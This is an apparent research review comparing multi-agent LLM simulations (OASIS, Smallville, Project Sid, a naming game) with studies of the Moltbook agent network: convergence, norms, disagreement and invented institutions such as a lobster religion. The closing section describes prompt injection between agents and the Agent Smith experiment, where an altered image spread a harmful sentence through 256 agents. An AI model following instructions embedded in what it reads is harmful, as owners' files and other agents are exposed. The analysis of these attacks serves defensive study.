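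In standard models of human opinion, a group can never move outside the range of opinions it started with. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, for example, this is because people keep mixing the opinions they hear with their own first opinion. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) estimates an "anchor" for each agent, a position that keeps pulling the agent's answers toward it. In some model families, the anchor matches the agent's first opinion and the group stays within its starting range, but in others the anchor lies elsewhere and the group moves outside that range.

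Chuang and colleagues describe the runs with strong confirmation bias as fragmentation. However, the final spread of 1.52 for true claims is almost the same as the starting value of 1.49, and the spread for false claims is lower. The agents mostly kept the disagreements the researchers wrote into their personas and did not drift further apart.

### Harder opinions and copied dislikes in OASIS

To test polarization, Yang and colleagues used 196 agents based on real X users with large followings. The agents discussed whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel or continue with ordinary ones. Their prompts started them all with cautious views. Every 10 time steps, the agents answered a questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether their advice had become more cautious than at the start. Their advice grew more cautious over 80 steps, especially when the agents ran on a version of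 the model without safety guardrails.

Polarization here means that a group leaning one way comes to lean further that way. The agents did not split into opposing camps, and were unlikely to, because they all started on the same side. The judge's comparisons show the direction of the change but not its size. Yang and colleagues report no control group that answered the questionnaires without reading other agents' posts, so some of the shift may have come from the model or from repeated questioning.

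By contrast, when the researchers added generated users, for totals of 10,196 and 100,196 agents, the advice of the same 196 agents became more varied and more helpful. The run with a million agents compared four true news stories with four fabricated ones and did not test polarization or herding. More of the agents' posts resembled the fabricated stories. This seems to conflict with the tendency of the ten-agent groups to move toward the truth, but the researchers measured resemblance by shared vocabulary, so a post that debunked a false story could count as resembling it.

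The herding test used 116,932 real Reddit comments and 3,600 agents. Each comment started with one like, one dislike or no vote. After 40 time steps, comments that started with a like had similar scores among agents and people. Agents followed the crowd more than people did only when a comment started with a dislike. People tended to offset the dislike with likes, while agents added more dislikes or gave fewer likes.

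In a second version, the agents commented on 21,919 posts containing false statements. With 100 agents, an initial like or dislike made no difference. With 10,000 agents, posts that started with a dislike drew comments that disagreed more strongly with the false statement, while an initial like still had no effect. The prediction from OASIS is therefore that a single dislike should bring more criticism on a large agent network.

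### Twenty-four agents agree on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how agents reach agreement when no answer is correct. In each game, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each named one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt included its last five games and an instruction to maximize its own score, but not the fact that it belonged to a larger group.

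Every group settled on a single letter, whichever of four models the agents ran on. With three of the models, this took at most 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 agents and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Groups were more likely to settle on some letters than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of first games, statistically indistinguishable from half. By the third game, they picked it in 56.3%. The increase came from how the model handled failure. An agent that had lost with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, but one that had lost with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. The resulting preference for M grew as more agents came across M in successful games.

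Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established choice. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. The 2% result comes from groups of 48, so it means a single agent. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Agreement is unsurprising in a game that rewards it, and critics called it trivial that a model repeats a letter that has just won. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the experiment wasn't testing whether conventions form under arbitrary conditions. It defends the findings that some letters win more often than others and that small minorities have a strong influence. This defense is reasonable, but it limits what the result predicts for a site that doesn't reward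 matching.

### Four reports that point in different directions

The simulations don't support a single forecast. Opinions moved toward the truth in the ten-agent groups, which discussed facts the model already knew. They moved toward greater caution in the novelist's dilemma, which had no right answer, and toward an arbitrary letter in the game that rewarded agreement. Opinions became less varied in the ten-agent groups but more varied when OASIS grew. The different set-ups explain much of this. The model's own leanings also affected the outcome in the ten-agent groups and the letter game.

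In Smallville, instruction tuning, the training that makes a language model follow requests, seemed to have made the agents too polite and cooperative. The designers presented this as an error. Other agents suggested that Isabella turn her Valentine's party into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. Neither idea suited her character, but she rarely said no. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

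This example contains two predictions. The first is that agents will seldom disagree, and the second is that an agent will take on the interests of those it talks to. Researchers have tested the second prediction more thoroughly on Moltbook.

### How Li and colleagues looked for socialization

Li and colleagues used the Sentence-BERT model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Posts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the posts have little in common.

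After the first few days, the average embedding of one day's posts across the site was almost identical to any other day's, but individual posts remained very different from one another. These results are compatible because a forum with half its posts about code and half about philosophy has the same average every day, even if no member ever moves closer to another. Each post also became somewhat more similar to its ten nearest neighbors during the first three days, but not after that. New phrases kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing.

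For each agent with at least ten posts, the researchers compared the average of its earlier posts with the average of its later ones. Most agents changed only modestly and in no common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's overall average as toward it. The most active agents changed least, partly because an average of 100 posts varies less by chance than an average of five.

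Stable writing could still hide small responses to other agents, so Li and colleagues tested two possible causes of change directly: votes and conversation.

### Net progress, with an example

The test of votes compares one batch of an agent's posts, for example ten in a row, with its next batch. The researchers take the top and bottom 30% of the first batch by score (upvotes minus downvotes). They then check whether the next batch is closer in meaning to the top posts and further from the bottom ones, measuring distance as 1 minus cosine similarity.

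net progress = change in distance from the worst posts − change in distance from the best posts

Suppose an agent's three best posts are about debugging and its three worst are poems. The numbers below are invented.

| | Distance from best posts | Distance from worst posts |
|---|---|---|
| Current ten posts | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Next ten posts | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Change | −0.08 | +0.05 |

The agent's net progress is 0.05 − (−0.08) = 0.13. A positive score means that it has moved toward what other agents rewarded.

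A single score of 0.13 could be luck, since almost any change of subject brings an agent closer to some of its old posts than to others. Li and colleagues therefore shuffled the votes among the posts in the batch and recalculated the score. Shuffled scores center on zero, because swapping the best and worst posts reverses the sign. If agents learned from votes, the real scores would tend to be higher than the shuffled ones, but the two sets almost coincided. Comparing word sequences instead of meanings gave the same result.

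The test of conversation found that an agent's own posts did not become more or less similar to a post after the agent commented on it. The test compared, for example, the agent's 20 posts before the comment and the 20 after it with the post.

The results describe only unusually prolific accounts. An account needed 20 posts to fill two batches of ten and 40 for the test of conversation, while the average author in the data wrote between seven and eight. Some of these prolific accounts were probably scripts, which cannot learn. Votes were also a weak signal. In the longer collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. If most posts in a batch have the same score, the choice of "best" and "worst" posts is close to random, and the real scores will look like shuffled ones even if agents do respond to votes.

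The agents may also have had little room to converge. Many of them run on similar models and may have sounded alike from their first post. The tests measure change, so they would not detect similarity that was already there.

### MoltNet's case for rewards and norms

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more responsive society. It combines ten public collections into a dataset of 148,335 agents and about a million posts, running to 28 February. It concludes that agents respond strongly to social rewards, adopt their communities' conventions and defend those conventions against intruders.

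To test whether rewards affected posting, the researchers calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. They took a share above 50% as a sign that success had led to more posting. The average was about 60% among the agents with the most karma, but only about 35% at the middle of the karma ranking. By the study's own standard, many agents posted less after their greatest success.

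The measure also has no baseline for chance. If an agent has *n* posts and each is equally likely to be its best, the expected share of its posts that come after the best one is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 33% for three posts and 45% for ten, so agents with little karma could have low shares because they wrote few posts. A share of 60% is higher than this formula gives for any number of posts, but an agent would also reach it if votes had been easier to get earlier. Repeating the calculation with shuffled votes, as Li and colleagues did, would help to separate these possibilities.

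Feng and colleagues also found that agents' posts matched their personas less closely after their best post. Among 9,214 agents with a usable persona and at least three posts, average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of agents. But similarity to the persona fell over time anyway. In a related analysis that also included comments, it went from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh. The comparison therefore needs a control, such as the change after a randomly chosen post.

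Token minting may explain some of the drop. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 minting posts, 96% of that day's total. Minting code doesn't resemble any agent's persona, so an agent that began minting after its best post would appear to have drifted because of upvotes. The researchers do not describe removing such posts from this analysis.

Their evidence on conventions concerns form. They grouped the posts in 189 submolts into 861 clusters of similar texts and gave a language model the ten posts closest to the center of each cluster. The model labeled 406 clusters as having a clear norm, and 130 of the submolts had at least one such cluster. The researchers checked the model on minting posts, which a simple text search can identify with certainty. It identified these almost perfectly, but this is little evidence of how well it identifies subtler patterns.

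Recurring patterns can also arise without agents influencing one another. One prolific account can fill a cluster by itself, and agents on the same model may independently write posts with the same structure. Most communities also didn't keep to one subject. Of the 863 that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 92.5% contained nearly every topic, and the chess community covered almost everything except chess.

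The two datasets overlap heavily, and their different endpoints explain only part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' data stop on 8 February, one day before the minting flood, and they removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times. A longer and less filtered dataset will contain more uniform posts. The studies differ more in what they measured. An agent can post more after a success, and can abandon its persona, without moving toward the kind of post that succeeded. Only the net-progress test measures that movement and compares it with chance, so its negative result deserves more weight than *MoltNet*'s positive one, despite the test's bias toward prolific accounts.

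### Complaints and warnings

Some agents objected to what others posted. Feng and colleagues looked at 160 submolts that were not about cryptocurrency and found 886 posts discussing the minting, not counting the minting posts themselves. Of these, 305 were complaints, for example that the feed was 90% code. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that both received minting posts and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed minting without having received any.

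"Enforcement" is a strong word for this. The dataset contains about 597,000 minting posts, or roughly 2,000 for every complaint. A community counted as complaining if it produced just one complaint, and agents that mint in other communities may never see that complaint.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied replies to posts that tell other agents to do something. According to the summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues, the study examined 39,026 posts, about 18% of which contained such instructions. Potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that upheld a norm, such as warnings against unsafe behavior. Manik and Wang interpret this as an early form of social regulation without human participants or central moderators.

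A simpler explanation is that companies train language models to warn about risky actions. A model that has never visited Moltbook might give the same warning if shown the same post, just as GPT-3.5 moved toward the truth about global warming without talking to anyone. Running that comparison would show whether the community has any effect on the warnings. Manik and Wang suggest using records of the actions agents executed, which could show whether a warning changes agents' behavior.

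Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, report no evidence that agents enforce norms, based largely on votes. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Both findings can be true, since an agent can write a warning under a post without downvoting it.

### How rare is disagreement?

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether comments engage with what they reply to, using a classifier trained on human debates and social media conversations. The classifier sorts pairs of messages by whether one supports, contradicts or rephrases the other, or has no argumentative connection to it. It labelled 34.18% of pairs as support, 1.26% as rephrasing, 0.01% as contradiction and 64.55% as having no connection.

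The first two levels of discussion contain about 639,000 such pairs, so 0.01% would be about 64 disagreements. Irrelevant comments partly explain the low number, because a comment that ignores a post can't contradict it. But even among pairs where the comment was related to the post, fewer than one in 2,000 was a contradiction.

The figure is implausibly low. The classifier was trained on human writing, and agents may disagree in ways it doesn't recognize, for instance by praising a post and then adding a reservation that undermines it. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't report checking its accuracy on Moltbook comments. In a separate analysis, they labeled 3.1% of posts and comments, about 78,000 texts, as toxic, a category that covers insults, harassment and demeaning language. Some of these texts attack people or groups rather than the previous speaker, but it seems very unlikely that so many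 toxic texts came with only a few dozen contradictions.

*MoltNet* suggests a much higher rate than 0.01%. It used a small GPT model to label comments that were hostile toward another agent, and found that 3.6% of comments under non-hostile posts were hostile, compared with 13.7% under hostile posts. Hostility and logical contradiction are different measures, so the two studies' rates need not match exactly, but 3.6% is 360 times 0.01%. Disagreement on Moltbook is probably uncommon, but nobody has measured its rate well.

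The same model also labeled Reddit posts and comments, so the comparison between agents and people is more reliable than either absolute figure. Hostility was about equally common in posts on the two sites, but much more common in human comments than in agent comments. Agents expressed more joy and trust than people did, and less anger.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that agents prefer to disengage from hostility, because most hostile comments received no reply. But hardly any comment on Moltbook receives a reply, friendly or not, so we would expect most hostile comments to go unanswered even if agents were indifferent to their tone.

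The rarity of downvotes is the other sign of missing conflict. In the data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts and comments together received 20,424 downvotes and about 4 million upvotes, so downvotes made up 0.5% of all votes, far below the Reddit baseline of 10% to 20%. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes, but this is weaker evidence because few comments received any votes.

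The gap is large, but it may reflect the agents' routine more than their tolerance. Agents mostly follow Moltbook's checklist, which had no voting step until about 1 March. The step added then was to upvote what they enjoyed. A lack of downvotes is therefore weak evidence of agreement, and the tone of the comments is better evidence.

### Convergence, herding, polarization and politeness

The simulations' record on convergence is mixed. Tests of votes and comments on Moltbook *contradicted* the idea that agents take on the interests of those they talk to, as Isabella did in Smallville, at least for prolific agents over thirteen days. A forecast based only on Reddit would also have been wrong, since people do adjust to the communities they join. Chuang and colleagues' control condition, in which agents never interacted, was the better forecast because it showed how much of an agent's opinion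 comes from its model.

Agreement on facts and on arbitrary names is untested, because Moltbook doesn't repeatedly put one question to a fixed group or give agents points for matching each other's words. The closest thing to a shared convention is the minting code, but the token scheme dictated its format and owners could make money by using it.

The kind of herding that would count as a successful prediction by OASIS is also *untested*. OASIS agents followed the crowd more than people did only after a dislike, and dislikes are too rare on Moltbook for this to matter much. As with preferential attachment, vote totals can't show whether agents copy earlier votes or just see popular posts more often. A proper test would give randomly chosen posts one early upvote or downvote and compare them with untouched posts.

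The prediction about polarization is also untested. Opinions hardened in OASIS while writing barely changed on Moltbook, but Li and colleagues measured what posts were about, not how extreme they were. An agent that went from recommending caution to insisting on it would hardly move in their analysis. Moltbook's agents also did not start on the same side of a single question.

Moltbook's agents are less hostile in comments than people are, and the Smallville simulation anticipated this politeness better than human forums did. Smallville's designers had seen that instruction-tuned agents seldom say no, whereas anyone extrapolating from Reddit would have expected arguments in the comments and a steady flow of downvotes. Smallville did not predict that part of the calm would come from agents not engaging with one another at all. Isabella, one of its agents, listened to every suggestion before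 she agreed to it.

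## Roles, rules and religion

Moltbook's agents seldom answered one another, but within days of the site's launch they had a lobster-themed religion, many posts about governance and tokens they promoted as their own currency. Altera's *Project Sid* had reported division of labor, taxpaying and a spreading religion among Minecraft agents in 2024, so it looks like the closest thing to a forecast of these institutions. How close it came depends on what Altera gave its agents at the start, and on whether Moltbook's institutions did anything after someone announced them.

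### How a Project Sid agent works

Most agents at the time finished one step before starting the next. Altera wanted agents that could talk, move and plan at once, so its software runs ten modules in parallel, including ones for memory, goals, speech and game skills. All of them read from and write to a shared record of the agent's current state.

Modules that run separately can contradict each other. In Altera's example, one agent asks another for a pickaxe. The second agent replies "Sure thing!" through its speech module while another module sends it off to explore. The first agent may then try to mine with a pickaxe it never received. To prevent this, a module called the cognitive controller receives a filtered summary of the agent's state, makes one high-level decision and passes it to the speech and action modules.

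The social awareness module is the important part for group behavior. It tracks what other agents are doing and how they seem to feel. In a small test, a chef with a limited supply of food gave it mainly to the characters he thought valued him most. Altera could also switch the module off to see which group behavior disappeared.

| Experiment | Agents | Runs | What Altera supplied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
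| Roles | 30 | 3 per condition | A shared goal and identical personalities | Agents without social awareness |
| Taxes | 29 | 4 per condition | The tax law, the voting procedure and three campaigners | A constitution that votes could not change; simpler agents |
| Ideas and religion | 500 | 1 | A religion and 20 priests | None |

### Thirty villagers and their jobs

In the first experiment, 30 agents lived in one village for 20 minutes. Their shared goal was to survive and build an efficient village, and they all had the locations of the farmland, the pasture, the forest and a cave full of ore. Every five to ten seconds, the model set a subgoal for each agent based on a summary of what the others were doing. Afterward, GPT-4o read the subgoals in sets of five and assigned each agent a role, such as farmer, miner, guard or blacksmith.

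Agents in the village took on a mix of roles, and most kept them. Without the social awareness module, the roles were more alike and did not last. When Altera changed the shared goal to a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists, and in an artistic village, some became curators and collectors. Agents also acted according to their roles. Farmers gathered seeds, and artists spent much of their time picking flowers.

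Some of this stability came from the prompt, which told the model to keep the current subgoal unless the agent had already achieved it. In one of Altera's examples, an "engineer" has the same sentence about advanced farming techniques five times in a row, and Altera concedes that this agent could also count as a farmer. The instruction can't explain the whole result if the agents without social awareness also received it. But these agents had a common job to divide, and their subgoals directly affected which actions they chose. The experiment is good evidence that agents can divide work when they see what others are doing, but it provides little evidence about places where there is no common work.

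### A tax law without police

The tax experiment had 25 ordinary agents, three campaigners and an election manager. Every two minutes, the ordinary agents received a signal to put part of their belongings into a community chest. They also commented on the constitution and voted on amendments that the election manager drafted from their comments. The amended constitution took effect halfway through the 20-minute run.

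Before the vote, agents paid about 20%, as the law required. When the campaigners opposed taxes, the agents voted for a lower rate and payments fell to about 9%. When they favored taxes, payments rose. Payments stayed the same in runs where votes could not change the constitution, so the agents were responding to the written law and not directly to the campaign. Simpler agents, which had only memory, game skills and the cognitive controller, paid more in the second half whichever side campaigned.

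The voters settled on a new tax rate of 5–10%, but the figure did not originate with them, since Altera's sample persona for an anti-tax campaigner already names "around 5-10%" as the right level. Altera also left out police because they would have complicated the experiment, so no agent risked punishment for keeping its belongings. The agents received the law as text and a signal when payment was due. Under those conditions, obeying the law is hard to tell apart from a language model's general tendency to follow instructions.

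### Twenty priests in Meadowbrook

In the last experiment, Altera ran 500 agents for two and a half hours across six towns and the surrounding countryside. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and the rest had randomly generated personalities. The priests' personas described them as passionate believers determined to convert as many others as possible. All 20 started in Meadowbrook, where they made up most of the 33 residents.

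The run could therefore show how a religion spreads but not how one begins. Altera counted agents that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as direct converts, and those that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as indirect converts. Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts traveled.

This definition of conversion is loose. An agent that declined an invitation from the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster would count as a convert if it repeated the name. Agents could also move up the scale but never down, so the number of believers could not fall even if converts lost interest.

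Altera traced other ideas by searching the agents' goals for keywords. Environmental projects were popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, while agents in the countryside produced fewer such ideas per agent. Personalities were random and there was only one run, so who started where may be enough to explain the differences between towns. A language model compiled the list of ideas, which includes talent shows, meditation circles and "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents relied too much on one resource.

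### A society in three to five days

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about institutions on Moltbook. It reports that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organized religion within three to five days. The data end on 5 February and cover 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

The claim rests on keyword counts: 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion. These counts can show that agents wrote about rules and markets, but not that they had any. Keyword counts can also greatly overstate how often agents discussed a topic. The same paper reports cryptocurrency terms in 55.5% of posts, but Zhang and colleagues note that the figure is inflated because one of the terms, "MOLT", also matches the site's name. Only 35 posts explicitly discussed the MOLT token.

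Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted about 2.5 million posts and comments by subject and put 0.3% under politics, which covers governments, policies and political figures. This doesn't directly contradict the governance count, since a post about how agents should rule themselves might fall under "viewpoint", a much larger category that includes abstract discussion of power. But it suggests that very little of the discussion concerned an actual government.

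The timeline is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe "tribal bonding" on days 1 and 2, when agents mostly introduced themselves, then "institution building" on days 3 and 4, and a "stable society" from day 5. But they count only 149 agents on 30 January, the third day of their data, so nearly all the agents in the later phases had missed the first. The change in topics may therefore reflect the arrival of new agents more than a society developing. The stable phase covers only five days, and the site was down for part of that time.

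The religion Crustafarianism is the most concrete of the institutions. It treats consciousness as a kind of molting and has five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb and a hope of survival through backups of SOUL.md, the file that holds an agent's persona. Zhang and colleagues found 50 submolts devoted to religion, of which Crustafarianism's was the most notable, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Those subscribers were about 0.2% of the agents in their data, though other agents may have mentioned the religion elsewhere on the site.

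### Who started them

The earliest Crustafarian post that Li found dates from 20:40 UTC on 29 January. It declared the Church of Molt open and advertised 63 remaining "Prophet seats". The account's irregular posting times are weak evidence that a person had prompted it. Li also considers the absurd humor and the exact number of seats typical of a human writer, but a language model can easily produce a mock-religious announcement. An owner could also have supplied the idea and left the wording to the model, in which case there would be no clear answer to whether a person or an agent founded the church.

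In *Prophet bots*, Hyde (2026) asks whether agents could have created a religion at all, and illustrates the question with artwork from the church's website. The website shows that someone worked on the church outside Moltbook, but this could have been a person or an agent, since an agent with the right tools can also build a website. By Li's count, the religion made up only 0.51% of content on Moltbook even before it declined.

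There is no comparable evidence about governments. Zhang and colleagues count words about governance, but they don't name any government or identify a founder, members or decisions.

The evidence suggests that human operators drove the token economy. Zhang and colleagues found the same CLAW minting post 2,411 times under 136 agent names, a pattern they associate with accounts that share an owner. Owners' desire to profit from a token could explain these posts without agents having invented an economy.

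Cha and Kim examined who speaks for agents as a group in later posts. They looked for posts in which an agent identified itself as one of the world's AI agents and made at least two of three further claims: that agents share a situation, that they differ from some other group, and that they deserve or owe something. In the 15 days they studied, 26 of the 227 authors in their analysis wrote at least one such post. The two most prolific authors wrote 44% of these posts, and the top five wrote 62%.

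The exact shares are uncertain because the analysis covers only 78 such posts, which a language model identified. A second model classified only 19 of 50 of the first model's positive cases as positive. Cha and Kim compare the leading authors to activists who shape how a movement presents itself, but add that a few busy accounts with suitable prompts or training would produce the same data. In that case, the closest match in Project Sid would be the priests, whose zeal Altera had written into their personas.

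### Communities without a subject

Moltbook had thousands of single-subject forums, called submolts, which are a modest kind of institution. Most never became active. Zhang and colleagues report that in the first nine days, 47.3% of submolts went inactive within an hour of their creation. One automated account had reserved 30.1% of the submolts in their data, and only a tenth of those ever received a post. Submolts created near the end of the nine days had little time to attract posts, but the Passau data, which cover a longer period, show the same pattern. The median submolt there had two posts, and only 863 of 5,400 had at least ten.

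To find out whether these 863 kept to a subject, Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted their posts into 13 topics and calculated each community's Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of a community's posts on one topic, and the sum runs over all the topics present. Entropy is 0 if every post is on the same topic and highest if all 13 topics are equally common. The researchers considered a community focused if it scored below 1.0, and only 12 did. They called a community a "melting pot" if it scored 2.0 or more, as 92.5% did.

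Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the melting pots as containing nearly every topic in similar proportions, but a score of 2.0 doesn't require that. Four equally common topics are enough if the logarithm has base 2, and between seven and eight if it is natural. In the typical community, the most common topic accounted for about 23% of posts, three times what it would have in an even split. The communities were heavily mixed, but less so than the description implies.

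*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found that English-language posts from the site's first week were much more focused. It grouped their titles into six broad themes.

| Submolt | Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| m/philosophy | Consciousness and identity | 73% |
| m/clawnch | Tokens and markets | 71% |
| m/trading | Tokens and markets | 70% |
| m/consciousness | Consciousness and identity | 69% |
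| m/crypto | Tokens and markets | 66% |
| m/general | Consciousness and identity | 32% |

In the Passau data, by contrast, cryptocurrency made up only 23% of m/crypto, and the most common topic in m/philosophy was AI and technology. The results differ partly because the studies label topics differently. An agent's post about its own consciousness fits a philosophy community under one scheme but may count as AI and technology under the other. Sorting posts into six broad themes rather than 13 narrower ones also makes any community look more focused. The studies also cover different periods, so some communities may have lost their focus as they grew.

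The early figures show some sorting by topic, since posts on consciousness and identity were more than twice as common in m/philosophy as in m/general. But these figures cover only a few of the largest communities, while the Passau figure covers every community with at least ten posts. Some popular submolts probably had a recognizable subject in the first week, but most others never acquired one.

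### Agents and their profiles

In Project Sid, an agent's role predicted what it did. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the description in their profile. Most profiles were vague, with 62.0% mentioning AI or technology and 18.3% calling the agent a helper or assistant.

The 97.9% figure mainly reflects where agents post. Moltbook's instruction files used m/general in every example of how to post, and most posts went there. An agent with a gardening profile that posted only about gardening would still count as a mismatch if it posted in m/general.

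Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that the wording of an agent's profile and its posts overlapped by only 2.3% on average. This number is low partly because profiles are short. If a profile had ten different words and the agent's posts used all ten in a total vocabulary of 430 words, the overlap would still be 2.3%. A better test would compare the meaning of each agent's posts with its own profile and with the profiles of randomly chosen agents.

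Even a perfect measure might find a weaker link on Moltbook than in Minecraft. Altera's software gave each agent its current subgoal whenever the agent decided what to do next. A Moltbook profile is a public description, and the owner may have written something quite different in the persona file that the model receives.

### What the institutions did

The best evidence of activity beyond the posts is financial. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 unique Ethereum addresses on Moltbook and confirmed that 3,529 of them had a history of transactions. This doesn't show whether agents or their owners made the payments, or whether the payments were related to Moltbook. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* reports that some agents also wrote about hiring one another and paying for their own servers, but these posts don't prove that any paid work took place.

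Zerhoudi and colleagues labeled 48.5% of posts and comments on economic subjects as malicious, a category that includes scams and other illegal activity. They assigned the labels automatically by comparison with 44,376 hand-labeled posts, so the exact share is uncertain.

Moltbook's operator set the rules that applied to everyone on the site. On 14 February, it added a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general to skill.md. The ban is roughly comparable to Altera's tax law, since agents received both as text. Cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If the shares and the daily counts cover the same days, posts on other subjects fell by about 79%, almost as much as cryptocurrency posts, so the ban may explain little of the drop. After 25 February, the cryptocurrency share rose to 53.1%.

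Altera's taxpayers were far more obedient, which is unsurprising because their software supplied each of them with the law. But a script can post minting code without reading skill.md, and its owner has a financial reason to ignore the file.

Moltbook's churches didn't have much success at recruiting either. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on to other agents. They found several attempts to spread such ideas on Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Pastafarianism spread under much better conditions in Project Sid, where a large group of priests kept preaching to neighbors who could hear them.

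### Familiar stories or new institutions

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data. Language models learn from human writing, which includes stories about machines that become conscious, jokes about invented religions and many proposals for online communities, so a model could write a founding document on any of these themes without interacting with another agent.

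Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from outside Moltbook. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked a language model to write messages that would spread various beliefs and actions among agents. After they removed hints about memory loss from the request, 53% of the messages still mentioned consciousness or persistence, and 85% used science-fiction language about "nodes" that must align. Most other models they tested showed similar patterns. A message designed to last might naturally mention persistence, but some of these messages promoted a love of whales, which is no obvious reason to use science-fiction language. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that Claude 4 tends to drift toward the topic of consciousness when it talks to itself, so these themes can appear without a society of agents.

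Training material can explain the form of the religion, but not everything in it. The lobster comes from the names OpenClaw and Moltbook, which both refer to crustaceans. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* describes newcomers who greeted the site with lobster emojis and references to a "Crustacean Code". Whoever wrote the first Crustafarian texts combined this branding with the form of an internet parody religion. They also added a new detail, the promise of an afterlife in a backup file, which fits software better than people.

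The site's own suggestions explain little of what agents posted. Li found that 1.37% of posts followed a prompt in skill.md to discuss life as an AI, whereas *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* classified 31% of early English-language posts as being about consciousness and identity. Some habits, such as near-identical self-descriptions, survived every change to Moltbook's instruction files, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute them to the models themselves. That is plausible, but OpenClaw's default persona file or the owners' prompts could also explain them, since Moltbook's edits changed neither.

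An institution can be real even if its form is copied. People who write a constitution also borrow from earlier ones, and the result becomes a government when others act on it. If agents had built institutions like this, we would expect their members to return, make decisions and behave differently because of them. Zhang and colleagues report none of this for any church or government on Moltbook. Altera also acknowledges that agents built on human knowledge cannot show how democracy or money would arise from scratch.

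The training-material explanation therefore fits the evidence better. It explains why these institutions appeared so quickly and why their themes were stock ones, and it doesn't require the agents to have organized anything. An experiment could test it by giving many isolated agents Moltbook's instruction files and an empty feed. If they founded churches and proposed constitutions about as often as agents on the real site, contact with other agents would add little to the explanation.

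### In name and in practice

Project Sid only loosely *anticipated* the appearance of institutions. It showed that agents would discuss laws and repeat the language of a parody religion once someone had supplied the laws and the religion, and both kinds of talk later filled posts on Moltbook. Project Sid did not show agents founding a religion or a government, and it included nothing like the token schemes. Someone who knew only Reddit would also have expected joke religions, self-appointed leaders and cryptocurrency promotion on a new forum, so Altera deserves little credit for the match.

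No one has tested whether such institutions can work. Altera's villagers had a common job to divide, and its taxpayers had a chest to fill and a law that every agent received. Some agents declared a government on Moltbook, but it could not put its laws into other agents' prompts. The operator could do so through the instruction files, but it never asked the agents to vote on those files.

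## Harmful instructions passed between agents

Anything an agent posts on Moltbook can end up in another agent's prompt, though agents can't write laws into one another's standing instructions. An attacker can use posts to influence other people's agents. In two simulations from 2024, a harmful instruction passed from agent to agent until nearly all the agents carried it. Researchers have counted thousands of apparent attacks on Moltbook, but there is little evidence of how those attacks affected the agents that read them.

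### How reading can steer an agent

A language model receives the owner's instructions, the agent's notes and the posts the agent has just read as one sequence of text, so it can't always tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that the agent will read. In social engineering, the attacker uses persuasion instead, as a scammer does with people.

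The harm from a malicious instruction depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only post might spread spam, while one with access to its owner's files and messages could leak them. If the instruction also causes the agent to repeat it to other agents, it can spread without further work by the attacker.

The Smallville paper warned in 2023 that its agents might be vulnerable to manipulated prompts and to manipulated memories, where a conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it didn't. Park and colleagues did not test either risk. The AI Village's nonexistent mailing list was later an accidental example of a false memory.

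### An altered image among a million agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that could process images. Each had a small album of images and a record of its recent conversations. Each round, the software paired all the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered, and the software added the image to that agent's album.

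The researchers altered one image so that agents tended to pick it and to produce a harmful sentence when they saw it. They put it in a single agent's album and did not intervene again. In a population of 256, almost every agent had produced the harmful sentence by round 24.

The image spread exponentially at first, because each new carrier could pass it to other agents. Only the agent that asked the question could pass the image on, and about half of the carriers asked in any round, so the number of carriers could grow by at most half per round on average.

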